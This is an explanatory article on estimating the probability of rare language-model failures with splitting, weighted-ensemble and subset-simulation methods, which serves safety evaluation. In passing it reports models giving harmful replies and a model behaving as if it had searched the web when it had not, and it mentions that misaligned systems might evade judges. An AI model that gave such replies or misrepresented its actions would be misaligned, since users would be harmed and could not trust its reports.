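# Estimating rare model behaviours by copying promising trajectories

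## What is being estimated, and why ordinary sampling runs short

Rare-event estimation for language models means estimating the probability of a behaviour that occurs too rarely to measure by counting. The behaviour might be a reply that explains how to build a bomb, from a model trained to refuse, or a false claim to have searched the web. A model that produces one such reply in every hundred thousand will pass nearly any manual test, but will still produce many of them a day once millions of people use it. Physicists have faced the same problem since the early 1950s, when they wanted to know how often particles get through a barrier that stops almost all of them.

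### The target probability

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A random draw then picks one, the token joins the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The text generated so far is a prefix, and a complete run is a trajectory. For a prompt c and a trajectory x made of the tokens x₁ to xₖ, the successive draws give

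P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₖ | c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

All the randomness in the reply comes from these draws. A setting called temperature controls how random they are. At temperature 1, each token is drawn according to the model's probabilities, while at temperature 0 the most probable token is chosen, so the same prompt always yields the same reply. The probability of misbehaviour therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

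The judge is a classifier or rule that takes a finished trajectory and returns 1 if the trajectory shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The target p is the probability that the original model, given c, generates a trajectory that the judge scores as 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the query-risk of the prompt.

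Many judges return a score, so the evaluator has to pick a cut-off. Angell and colleagues used the judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The judge grades replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. The choice of cut-off affects the estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had a small story-writing model continue a tale that opens in a forest, and scored the results for toxicity. Plain sampling estimated p at about 0.000044 with a cut-off of 5 and about 0.00029, more than six times as high, with a cut-off of 3.

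Judges make mistakes too, and false alarms distort the estimate more when the behaviour is rarer. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 replies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Then about ten of every eleven flagged replies are harmless, and the estimate is about eleven times the true rate. More sampling doesn't correct this, whatever the method. A person can find the false alarms by reading every flagged reply, since there are so few. Misses are harder to check, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that evades the judge.

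So far the prompt has stayed fixed, but an evaluator can also draw it at random from a stated distribution. The target is then the average of p over that distribution. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) randomize only the prompt. Their models run at temperature 0, so the target is the share of random prompts after which the model ranks one particular token highest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) let both prompt and reply vary. Working at OpenAI, they took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a newer model generate the next reply. Evaluators without such records have to construct a distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) map random points from a simpler space into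 the space in which a second model represents its tokens. This gives the probability a definite meaning, but the resulting prompts may not resemble what people type.

An average over prompts can hide very different situations. If a model misbehaves one time in ten on a single prompt out of 10,000 and never on the rest, its average is 0.00001, the same as if every prompt carried a risk of 0.00001. Real models look more like the uneven case. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions, 25 times each, without trying to trick the target. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes with probability 0.00000013, and to the worst of its 25 rewordings with probability 0.28. Even a precise estimate for one fixed prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in deployment.

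### Why one in a million is not small

OpenAI reported more than 3 billion ChatGPT messages a day in August 2025 (Newsio, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users*, 2025). At that volume, a behaviour with an average probability of one in a million per reply occurs about 3,000 times a day, or over a million times a year. Traffic has probably grown since, as CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users across its products.

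Multiplying a one-in-a-million probability by the total number of queries works only if that probability is an average over the queries people actually send. For one fixed prompt, the right multiplier is the number of times people send that prompt, which may be zero. The result is also an expected count, so the actual number can vary from day to day. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. That makes one harmful reply a day on average, but about 37% of days would have none.

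### What plain sampling costs

Plain sampling means running the unmodified model N times, independently, and dividing the number of hits by N. Each run is a biased coin toss that comes up 1 with probability p, and the variance of one such toss is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent tosses divides the variance by N. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives the relative error:

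relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, and the expression is close to 1/√(Np). Since Np is the expected number of hits, precision depends almost entirely on the number of hits. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 hits, and so about 100/p runs, which is ten million when p = 0.00001. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

| True probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Chance that 10,000 runs show no instance |
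|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 million | 99% |

Published figures often rest on fewer hits than this. Liu and colleagues suggest on the order of a million samples for a probability around 0.00001, which buys about ten hits and a relative error of 32%. Angell and colleagues use 10,000 plain samples per prompt as their brute-force standard. An estimate of 0.001 from such a sample also means ten hits, and its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00048 to 0.0018. (The paper prints the upper end as 0.00018, which lies below the estimate and must be a slip.)

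Because hits are rare, even the reference values researchers use to check more sophisticated methods can be imprecise. For one story prompt, Liu and colleagues drew 1,048,576 plain samples and got a reference value of 0.0000124, which corresponds to 13 hits and a relative error of about 28%. Wu and Hilton used 2³² random prompts (about 4.3 billion) for each of their settings, but at the lowest probability they tested, one in a billion, the expected number of hits is still only about four.

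A large developer could manage ten million runs of a single prompt. At 500 tokens per reply, they would come to 5 billion tokens, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that its APIs process more than 15 billion tokens a minute. But Angell and colleagues studied 7,725 reworded prompts, and ten million replies to each would equal about 43 hours of those APIs' total traffic. That would cover only one behaviour in one version of one model, and it excludes the work of judging the replies. Researchers outside the large companies reach the limit far sooner. Liu and colleagues drew a million reference samples from a model with 33 million parameters, but only 10,000 with models of 7 and 8 billion.

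### What a clean record proves

An evaluator who sees no hits estimates p as zero, which is almost certainly wrong, but the result still gives an upper bound on p. The chance that n independent runs all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after n runs without a hit, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, since if p were any larger, all n runs would miss less than 5% of the time. After ten thousand replies without a hit, p could still be as high as about 0.0003 at that confidence level.

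The bound does not show how far below 3/n the true probability lies. Wu and Hilton point out that plain sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it returns zero for both. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method, noting that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is a little under 10%.

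A single harmless reply is very weak evidence that a model will not give a harmful one when sampled many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, taking one reply to each request at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the single reply, and to 74.0% at least once in the 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the rates were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on the single reply but reached only 63.9% over the 10,000, so the single-reply test could not show that it was safer than Llama-3.1-8B.

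### Bias, variance and relative error

An estimation procedure is biased if its estimates are wrong on average, and it has high variance if they differ widely from one repetition to the next. Relative error expresses this spread as a fraction of the true probability.

If a behaviour has a true probability of 0.001, 1,000 runs of plain sampling will produce one hit on average. The estimate will be 0 about 37% of the time, 0.001 another 37%, and 0.002 or more otherwise. Over many repetitions these estimates average 0.001, so the procedure is unbiased, but its relative error is about 100%.

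Now imagine a procedure that relies on a slightly wrong assumption and returns 0.0008 nearly every time. Its variance is close to zero and its bias is 20%. For a single attempt, it is a better choice than plain sampling because its expected squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, is far smaller. However, the evaluator can't remove the error by averaging repeated runs, as they could with an unbiased procedure, because the average would converge to about 0.0008 instead of the true value.

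An unbiased estimator can still be unreliable. If the true probability is 0.001, a procedure that returns 0.1 in 1% of runs and 0 in the rest is unbiased, because it averages 0.001. But its relative error is about 1,000%, and anyone who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate of zero.

One forecast by Williams and colleagues is a real example of bias. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. After release, they measured a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated and production settings. A larger simulation would have made their estimate more precise, but it would still have been wrong.

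Liu and colleagues use "relative error" for the distance between the average of their repeated estimates and a reference value, so it can be low even when single estimates vary widely. One of their configurations has a relative error of 1.0%, but the spread they report between single estimates is larger than the probability being estimated.

### Estimating a frequency and finding an example

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to provoke a failure, by people or by automated search. One success shows that the failure is possible, and a developer can then work on it. But red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so their success rate reveals little about how often the failure occurs in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tested this by comparing forecasts from representative conversations with forecasts from prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had provoked misbehaviour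 before. For the kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, forecasts from the representative sample got the direction of change right 92% of the time. Forecasts from the hand-picked prompts got it right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

A low frequency does not protect against an attacker. Wu and Hilton stress that inputs that are very rare under one distribution become common when somebody selects them on purpose, so an estimate of one in a hundred million on everyday traffic applies only to everyday traffic.

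In practice the tasks overlap, because a method that estimates p by adding up hits must first produce a hit. Wu and Hilton observe that estimating p by reweighting is therefore at least as hard as finding a failing input, and they want methods that give a positive estimate even when nobody can find one.

### Three ways round the cost

Some researchers keep the original model but pause its runs part-way, copy the promising prefixes and drop others, and use weights to correct for the copying. Others sample from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, then reweight the results to the original. Still others extrapolate to the rare event from events common enough to count. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, class one prominent extrapolation method as forecasting rather than direct estimation, since its strength is anticipating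 when rare failures will emerge as use grows.

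## The case for copying promising partial replies

Copying promising runs partway through is usually called splitting, and the idea is about 75 years old. Physicists, engineers and chemists used various forms of it for decades before Liu and colleagues applied one to language models in 2026. That form comes from protein simulations, but the principle is easiest to see in the problem that first led to the idea.

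### From particle shields to proteins

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris studied how particles pass through matter and published a short account in *Monte Carlo Method* (Householder, Forsythe and Germond, 1951), the proceedings of a 1949 symposium. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) quotes the account's central rule, which is that a particle splits in two when it enters a more important region. Each of the two gets "one-half the weight of the original particle", where weight is the share of the total probability that a particle represents. The two then move independently.

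Suppose a shield has ten layers, and each layer stops half the particles that reach it. One particle in 1,024 gets through, so a simulation of 1,000 particles yields about one success. If every particle splits in two each time it clears a layer, the copies make up for the losses, and on average about 1,000 particles get through, each with 1/1,024 of its original weight. The total weight that gets through is the same on average, but it is now spread over many light particles instead of depending on whether one heavy particle gets through.

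Interest revived in the 1990s, partly because new telecommunications standards required buffer overflows to be extremely rare, and engineers had to estimate how often they would happen. In 1991 M. and J. Villén-Altamirano described RESTART, a method that splits a simulated path whenever it crosses a threshold, even one it has crossed before. They presented it to a wider audience in *Restart* (Villen-Altamirano and Villen-Altamirano, 1994).

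The same idea is also called "go with the winners", a name coined by Aldous and Vazirani, according to *"Go with the Winners"-Simulations*. In *Go with the Winners*, Grassberger applied it to polymers, long chain molecules that a program can build step by step. The program copies partial chains whose weight has grown too high and deletes those whose weight has fallen too low. A reply grows token by token in much the same way, although Grassberger's chains usually grow by altered rules, and the weights have to correct for the change.

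Statistical physicists use a closely related method, the cloning algorithm, to study fluctuations far from a system's typical behaviour. *Sampling rare events across dynamical phase transitions* (2019) describes the steps. Each copy of the system first evolves on its own, then leaves a number of offspring that depends on a cloning factor. A factor of 2.3 means two offspring, with a 30% chance of a third, and a low factor can mean none. Finally, the program adjusts the population so that it neither explodes nor dies out. The average rate of the growth that the program had to cancel gives the quantity that the physicists want. Here too the copies evolve under modified dynamics, an important difference from Liu and colleagues' method.

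Huber and Kim (1996) introduced the weighted ensemble method in *Weighted-Ensemble Brownian Dynamics Simulations for Protein Association Reactions*. Two proteins drifting in a fluid react only if they meet in the right orientation, and an energy barrier can make that very rare. Huber and Kim treated each simulated pair of proteins as a packet of probability rather than a copy of the physical system. Packets can carry different amounts of probability, so a program can keep many tiny ones near the top of the barrier, where an ordinary simulation would have almost none. Huber and Kim divided the route to the reaction into bins and, after every time step, split and merged packets until each bin again held about the same number. The reaction rates agreed with those from direct simulation and took between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing time.

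The weighted ensemble is now a standard tool in molecular simulation. Donovan, Tapia and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Rare Event Sampling in Spatial Stochastic Systems Biology Models*, extended it to models of whole cells. Bogetti, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from a Ligand-Unbinding Stress Test for Weighted Ensemble Simulations*, tried it on a small molecule that takes seconds to leave its protein, a very long time at the scale of atoms. One of their lessons was about choosing the progress coordinate, the quantity used to identify which copies are moving towards the rare event, so this choice still needs care after three decades of the method's use.

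### Splitting with fixed levels

The simplest form of splitting requires a progress score, which is a number that indicates how near a partial run is to the behaviour. It also requires a few levels, which are thresholds on that score. For a harmful request, the first level might be that the model has not refused after 100 tokens, and the second that it has begun to give instructions after 200. The last stage ends with the judge's verdict on the whole reply. Write A₁ for passing the first level, A₂ for passing the second as well, and A₃ for passing both and then showing the behaviour. The probability of A₃ is

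P(A₃) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₂).

Each factor is the chance that a run clears one stage, given that it cleared the stage before. A probability of 0.001 can be the product of three factors of 0.1, each of which is easy to measure by counting.

Suppose the three stages are equally long and each has a true pass rate of 0.1. The evaluator starts 1,000 partial replies, or walkers, and runs them to the end of the first stage, where 96 pass. The evaluator drops the rest and replaces each of the 96 with ten or eleven copies, to make 1,000 walkers again. In the second stage 108 pass, and after another round of copying, 93 pass the third.

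| Stage | Walkers at the start | Weight of each | Walkers that pass | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 96 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.000096 | 108 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0000104 | 93 | 0.093 |

The estimate is 0.096 × 0.108 × 0.093 = 0.000964, and the true value is 0.001. Adding up the weights of the 93 final hits, about 0.0000104 each, gives the same estimate.

Each stage generates 1,000 pieces of text, each a third as long as a full reply, so the three stages together use as many tokens as 1,000 full runs. With that many tokens, plain sampling produces one hit on average and has a relative error of about 100%. In the split version, each stage produces about 100 successes and has a relative error of √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. When independent estimates are multiplied, their squared relative errors approximately add, so the error of the product is √3 times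 9.5%, or about 16%. Plain sampling would need around 37,000 runs to match that.

The advantage grows as the behaviour gets rarer. For a true probability of one in a million, the evaluator could use six stages, each covering a sixth of the reply, again with pass rates of 0.1 and 1,000 walkers. This still takes the equivalent of 1,000 full runs, and the relative error rises only to about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs for the same precision. At these pass rates, each tenfold drop in probability adds only one stage, but it multiplies the number of runs plain sampling needs for a given precision by about ten.

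These error figures assume that all survivors of a stage are equally likely to pass the next one. Suppose instead that one survivor in ten is certain to pass and the rest have no chance. The average pass rate is still 0.1, but the estimate now depends on how many of the 96 survivors are certain to pass. That number would be about ten, give or take three, which adds an error of around 30% in one stage. Making more copies of the same 96 prefixes would not reduce this error.

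The number of copies also matters. Glasserman and colleagues analyse a version in which every path that reaches a threshold splits into the same number of subpaths. If the pass rate is 0.1 and each survivor splits into 20, the population doubles at every level, and after ten levels the program has about a thousand times as many paths to run. If each survivor splits into five, the population halves at every level, and soon no paths are left. They recommend about 1/(pass rate) copies, ten in this case, so that on average one copy of each survivor reaches the next threshold. They proved that splitting is then close to the best that any rare-event method can achieve as the event becomes rarer. Fixing the number of walkers at 1,000 per stage, as in the example, keeps the population steady even when the pass rate isn't known in advance.

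Glasserman and colleagues also caution that their results hold under restrictions and that the method has limitations in higher-dimensional problems. Their main example is a queue. If jobs join one at a time, the queue can't reach a length of 30 without first passing 10 and 20. But a model's reply can end in misbehaviour without passing every level the evaluator chose. For example, a model may open with a refusal and then supply the instructions a paragraph later. An evaluator who drops every reply that has refused by token 100 will never see that case. The product of pass rates then estimates the probability of misbehaving after passing all the chosen levels, which can be lower than the p that the evaluator wants.

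The evaluator also has to set the levels beforehand. If one level has a pass rate of one in a thousand instead of one in ten, there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 walkers clears it, and the estimate is then zero. One remedy is to set the levels during the run, based on how far the walkers have got. *Analysis and Simulation of Rare Events for SPDEs* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2014) describes such an algorithm for a physical system with two stable states. The algorithm repeatedly selects the simulations that have got furthest and continues from those. The weighted ensemble deals with both problems by not requiring walkers to pass any level.

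### The weighted ensemble, step by step

Liu and colleagues begin with N empty replies to the same prompt, called walkers, and give each a weight of 1/N, so the weights sum to 1. The evaluator also chooses checkpoints, where the walkers pause during generation to be compared. Checkpoints can be placed anywhere, but the simplest choice is to space them a fixed number of tokens apart.

Between checkpoints, each walker continues independently. The original model, with its weights unchanged, generates the walker's next tokens as it would in ordinary use.

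At the checkpoint, the program sorts the walkers into bins whose members seem to have similar chances of ending in the behaviour. Ideally, it would sort them by prefix value, the true probability that a prefix ends in the behaviour when the original model continues it. Because that probability is unknown, the program uses a progress score, such as the judge's score for the unfinished text, or a grouping of the model's internal activations. The score doesn't have to estimate the prefix value, as long as it separates walkers with different chances of ending in the behaviour. Whether it can do so early in a reply is a separate question.

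The program then sets how many walkers each group will have in the next round. The only requirements are that the numbers total N and that every occupied group gets at least one walker. Liu and colleagues divide the walkers about equally among the occupied groups, so a group with a tiny share of the probability gets about as much computation as one that holds nearly all of it.

In an example with ten walkers, each starts with a weight of 0.1. At the first checkpoint, two look promising and eight do not, so the two groups have total weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Equal allocation gives each group five walkers, which share the group's weight equally.

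| Group | Before the checkpoint | Total weight | After the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 2 walkers of 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 walkers of 0.04 |
| Others | 8 walkers of 0.1 | 0.8 | 5 walkers of 0.16 |

There are still ten walkers with a total weight of 1, and each group's total probability is unchanged. The promising replies now get half the computation instead of a fifth, and each promising walker has a smaller weight in the final sum. Five of the eight unpromising replies remain, each with a larger weight because it also represents the ones that were dropped.

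The program chooses which prefixes survive by drawing with replacement from the old members of each group. On each draw, a prefix's chance of selection is its share of the group's weight. In the promising group, each of the two prefixes has a one-half chance on each of the five draws, so it leaves 2.5 copies on average. At a weight of 0.04 per copy, that makes 0.1, the weight the prefix had before. In the other group, each old prefix leaves 5/8 of a copy on average, at a weight of 0.16 per copy, which also makes 0.1. Any grouping preserves each prefix's weight on average in this way, and the proof that the final estimate is unbiased depends on it.

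The balance holds only on average. There is a 1 in 16 chance that all five draws pick the same promising prefix and the other is lost. In the unpromising group, about four of the eight prefixes survive on average, some in more than one copy. *Efficient characterisation of large deviations using population dynamics* (2017) describes a way of drawing that reduces this randomness in the cloning algorithm. The program gives each old walker a segment of a line, with a length proportional to its expected number of copies. It then places evenly spaced points along the line, starting from a random position, and copies a walker once for each point that falls in its segment. With the ten walkers here, this method would give each promising prefix two or three copies.

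Huber and Kim's original procedure changes the population less than Liu and colleagues' does. It splits only walkers that are much heavier than the average for their bin and merges only those that are much lighter. In their example, walkers of weight 0.01 and 0.02 merge into one of weight 0.03, which takes the first walker's position with probability 1/3 and the second's with probability 2/3. Liu and colleagues redraw every group at every checkpoint, so a group can lose some of its prefixes even when its size stays the same.

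The cycle of extending, grouping and redrawing repeats at each checkpoint. Suppose that at the next one, a single walker of weight 0.04 has moved into a third, still more promising group. If that group receives three places, the walker becomes three copies, each with a weight of about 0.013. Ten such splits would bring the weight of each copy below one in a million. A small population can therefore estimate a very small probability, whereas ten runs of plain sampling cannot give an estimate between 0 and 0.1.

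After the last stretch of text there is no redrawing. The judge scores each finished reply, and the estimate is the total weight of the hits:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N,

where wᵢ is the final weight of walker i, and hᵢ is 1 if the judge counts its reply as a hit and 0 otherwise. If the ten walkers had gone through only the first checkpoint, and two of the five light ones then ended as hits, the estimate would be 0.08. Merely counting hits would give 0.2, which is too high because the program had deliberately filled the population with promising replies. With no intermediate checkpoints at all, every weight stays at 1/N and the method becomes plain sampling.

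Unlike splitting with fixed levels, this procedure keeps the unpromising walkers. A reply that opens with a refusal and later supplies the instructions still counts, with the full weight of its group. That weight can be large. In the ten-walker example, one such reply would add 0.16 to the estimate. These replies don't bias the estimate, but they can greatly increase its variance.

Generating text differs from simulating proteins in ways that matter here. Huber and Kim measure a steady flow and return each packet that reaches the end to the beginning, while a reply starts once and stops once. The next token also depends on all of the preceding text, but later work showed that the method is still valid for processes whose next step depends on more than their present state, according to the overview of WESTPA, a software project for weighted ensemble simulations.

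### The advocates' argument

Liu and colleagues argue for copying on the grounds that every token comes from the original model. The procedure changes how often the model continues a given prefix, but not the probabilities of the tokens it samples. Each finished reply is therefore one that the deployed model could have written by the same sequence of random choices. The rival approach samples from an altered model, called a proposal model, and has to correct for every choice that the two models would make with different probabilities. The weighted ensemble's corrections use only the evaluator's records of how many walkers each group held and how much weight they carried, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the probability of any token.

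Liu and colleagues call their method training-free and contrast it with proposal methods, which typically need an extra procedure to learn a good proposal before estimation can start. Repeating that procedure could be a real burden for an evaluator with many prompts and many versions of a model. But the evaluator still has to choose the progress score, the number of groups and the position of the checkpoints, and poor choices lead to noisy estimates. Scoring every walker at every checkpoint also takes computation, especially if the judge is itself a large model.

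The variant that Liu and colleagues favour groups early prefixes by the model's internal activations, which an outside evaluator usually can't see. They point out that the algorithm doesn't require activations. An outsider could use the judge's score throughout, or group prefixes by similarity using a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. The estimate would remain unbiased, though it might vary more. The outsider would still need an interface that lets the model continue a partly written reply.

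Advocates also argue that the samples can be reused. Definitions of harm change, and an evaluator may decide after a compute-intensive run that the judge's cut-off was too strict or that the judge missed a whole class of replies. The final population of a weighted ensemble is a weighted sample of all the model's possible replies to the prompt, including harmless ones. An evaluator who has saved the texts and their weights can therefore revise the estimate just by judging the texts again and recomputing the sum. Liu and colleagues prove that the revised estimate is also unbiased.

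Proposal methods can fail when the definition of a behaviour is widened after sampling. Liu and colleagues consider an ideal proposal model, which produces only replies in the original category and in the right proportions. This model has no chance of producing the newly included replies, so reweighting its samples cannot recover them. The argument is weaker for real proposal models, which seldom give any reply a probability of exactly zero. Their old samples may still be usable, although the new category could be badly underrepresented. The weighted ensemble has a milder form of the same weakness because it directed its computation towards the old definition. If the new behaviour has little to do with the old progress score, the saved population may contain few or no examples of it, and the estimate would be unbiased but of little use.

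Copying also produces examples of the rare event, which physicists value at least as much as the probability. Bréhier and colleagues use splitting both to estimate how often their system crosses from one stable state to the other and to collect examples of the crossing. For a language model, the equivalent is a set of harmful replies together with the prefixes that led to them. Each reply has a weight that corrects for the copying, so a developer can see which routes to the failure are common in the original model and which are merely possible. However, many of the replies may share their opening sentences, so a hundred of them can be much less varied than a hundred sampled independently.

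### Copying a prefix and making the copies differ

This method depends on copying a partial reply with little compute. That is possible for text because a language model's next-token probabilities depend only on the prompt and the text so far, so a copy of the tokens is a complete copy of the run. Suppose an evaluator wants ten different 100-token endings to a reply that has reached 300 tokens. Continuing from copies takes 1,000 new tokens on top of the original 300. Generating ten separate 400-token replies would take 4,000, and nearly all of them would probably have gone in an uninteresting direction long before token 300.

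Copying a partial reply also takes little extra compute. As a model generates text, it usually stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Copies of the same prefix have identical intermediate results and can share one stored set. If the software discards that set at a checkpoint, the model has to process the prefix again, but it can process existing tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one by one. A weighted ensemble with N walkers generates about as many tokens as N plain runs, and the extra compute goes mainly to scoring the walkers and reprocessing some of the prefixes.

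Copies are useful only if they go on to differ. In Huber and Kim's simulations, a copy starts at exactly the position of its parent, and random jolts from the surrounding fluid soon drive the two apart. In a language model, the random sampling of each token separates the copies. At temperature 1, five copies of a prefix will usually produce five different continuations, provided that each has its own stream of random numbers. At temperature 0, all five continuations would be identical, so the evaluator would learn no more from them than from one, although the weights would still add up correctly.

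Even at temperature 1, copies can take many tokens to diverge. If the most probable next token has a probability of 99% at every step, a copy has an 82% chance of following the most probable path for 20 tokens and a 37% chance of following it for 100. If checkpoints are too close together, the evaluator would therefore be comparing and copying walkers that are still nearly identical. Raising the temperature would make the copies diverge faster, but it would also change the probability that the evaluator is trying to measure.

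In some settings, such as Wu and Hilton's, the reply has no randomness. To use splitting there, an evaluator has to vary the prompt or the model's activations instead of the continuation.

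## The case for copying and perturbing prompts or internal states

At temperature 0 only the prompt is random, so an evaluator has to copy whole prompts, picking the ones that came closest to producing the behaviour, and change each copy slightly. The changes have to follow a strict rule, because an evaluator who just edits prompts in a promising direction loses track of how probable the edited prompts were to begin with, and is red-teaming.

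### A random walk that stays above a level

The usual rule is a Markov chain, a series of random steps that each depend only on the current position. Suppose each walker is a list of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fixed procedure turns the list into a prompt. Some walkers' progress scores have passed a certain level. The evaluator wants more walkers above that level, in the same proportions as the original distribution would produce them.

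The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm does this by proposing small random changes and rejecting some of them. It accepts any change that takes a number to a more probable value, and accepts a change to a less probable value with probability equal to the new density divided by the old. On the bell curve, the density at 1.5 is 0.54 times the density at 1.0, so the algorithm accepts 54% of proposed moves from 1.0 to 1.5 and all proposed moves from 1.5 to 1.0. The evaluator then runs the model on the new prompt. If the score falls below the level, the walker returns to its old position, which counts a second time.

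These rejections keep the proportions right. Under the original distribution there are about 1.9 walkers near 1.0 for every one near 1.5, but a walker near 1.0 is only 54% as likely to move to 1.5 as a walker near 1.5 is to move to 1.0, so on average equal numbers move each way. A population that starts with the right proportions therefore keeps them however long it walks, while copies of the same walker gradually drift apart. Tiny steps leave the copies nearly identical, and large steps mostly land below the level and are rejected, so the walkers stay where they are.

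### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck built a full estimation method around such walks in 2001, and engineers have used it ever since to estimate how often structures fail. They called it subset simulation. With the settings that Eshra and colleagues use for language models, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 walkers from the original distribution, run the model on each and score the replies.
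2. Find the score that the best 100 walkers reach. This becomes the next level.
3. Keep those 100 and drop the other 900.
4. Start a Markov chain from each survivor and let it take nine steps without falling below the level. With their starting points, the 100 chains supply 1,000 walkers again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until at least a tenth of the walkers reach the target itself, then count how many do.

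Each level contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimate is

estimate = 0.1ᵏ × n/1,000,

where k is the number of levels below the target and n is the number of walkers in the last set that reach it.

One test estimated how often OLMo-3-7B writes a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had 479 tokens or more, so 479 became the first level. The longest tenth of the second set had 992 or more. In the third set, 38.5% of the replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.00385. The procedure took 2,800 runs of the model, since each set after the first needs only 900 new ones.

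Because the levels adapt in this way, the evaluator doesn't have to guess where to put them. The pass rate at each level is 0.1 by construction, and each further tenfold drop in probability takes another 900 runs. In an example with larger populations from *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a probability of 0.00001 with five levels of 20,000 walkers takes about 100,000 runs, a hundredth of what plain sampling needs for a 10% relative error.

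Because the scores are for finished replies, the target is the highest level on the same scale, and any reply that reaches it has also passed all the lower levels. However, every step of every chain requires a complete reply, with no shared text to save computation.

The 1,000 walkers at each level are also less informative than 1,000 independent ones, because neighbouring positions in a chain resemble each other. Choosing each level from the same scores it then splits adds a small bias. The chains can also miss part of the behaviour. If the prompts that cause the worst replies lie far from every survivor, and the prompts in between score below the level, small steps will not reach them.

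Webb and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to neural networks in 2019. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, they tested the robustness of image classifiers by perturbing the images directly with a random walk. This approach suits images because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, but words are discrete, so a language model needs some other space for the walk.

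### Perturbing prompts

Eshra and colleagues' solution, RARETRAP (September 2026), perturbs the numbers used to generate part of the prompt. Each walker is a list of 200 normally distributed numbers. A fixed formula maps the list to 40 points in the token-embedding space of a second model, the surrogate, and the token nearest each point goes into the prompt. A small change to the numbers replaces only some of the 40 tokens. The evaluator knows the density of the 200 numbers exactly, so the Metropolis–Hastings ratio is easy to compute. The method works without access to the internals of the model under test, because it uses only that model's responses to prompts.

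They measured two ways a model can waste computation. It can write a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, or one that repeats itself almost entirely, judged by how few of its two-, three- and four-token sequences are distinct. Some of the results for long replies follow.

| Model tested | Surrogate that defines the prompts | Probability of 20,000 tokens or more | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.0 | 200 |
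| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | itself | 0.545 | 200 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0093 | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort tested | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0131 | 1,900 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00131 | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.000335 | 3,700 |

The estimates from "as few as 200 evaluations" mentioned in the paper's abstract involved no copying. Eshra and colleagues first drew 200 plain samples for each combination of open-weight model, surrogate and behaviour, and stopped there if 20 or more were hits. This happened for 16 of the 40 combinations. The other 24 went through subset simulation and took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs.

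The gain is clearest in the rarer cases. With a true probability of 0.000335, 3,700 plain runs would produce about 1.2 hits and a relative error of about 90%. If the walkers at each level were independent, subset simulation would have a relative error of about 17% for the same number of runs. They are not independent, so the real error must be higher, but it could be several times 17% and still be below 90%.

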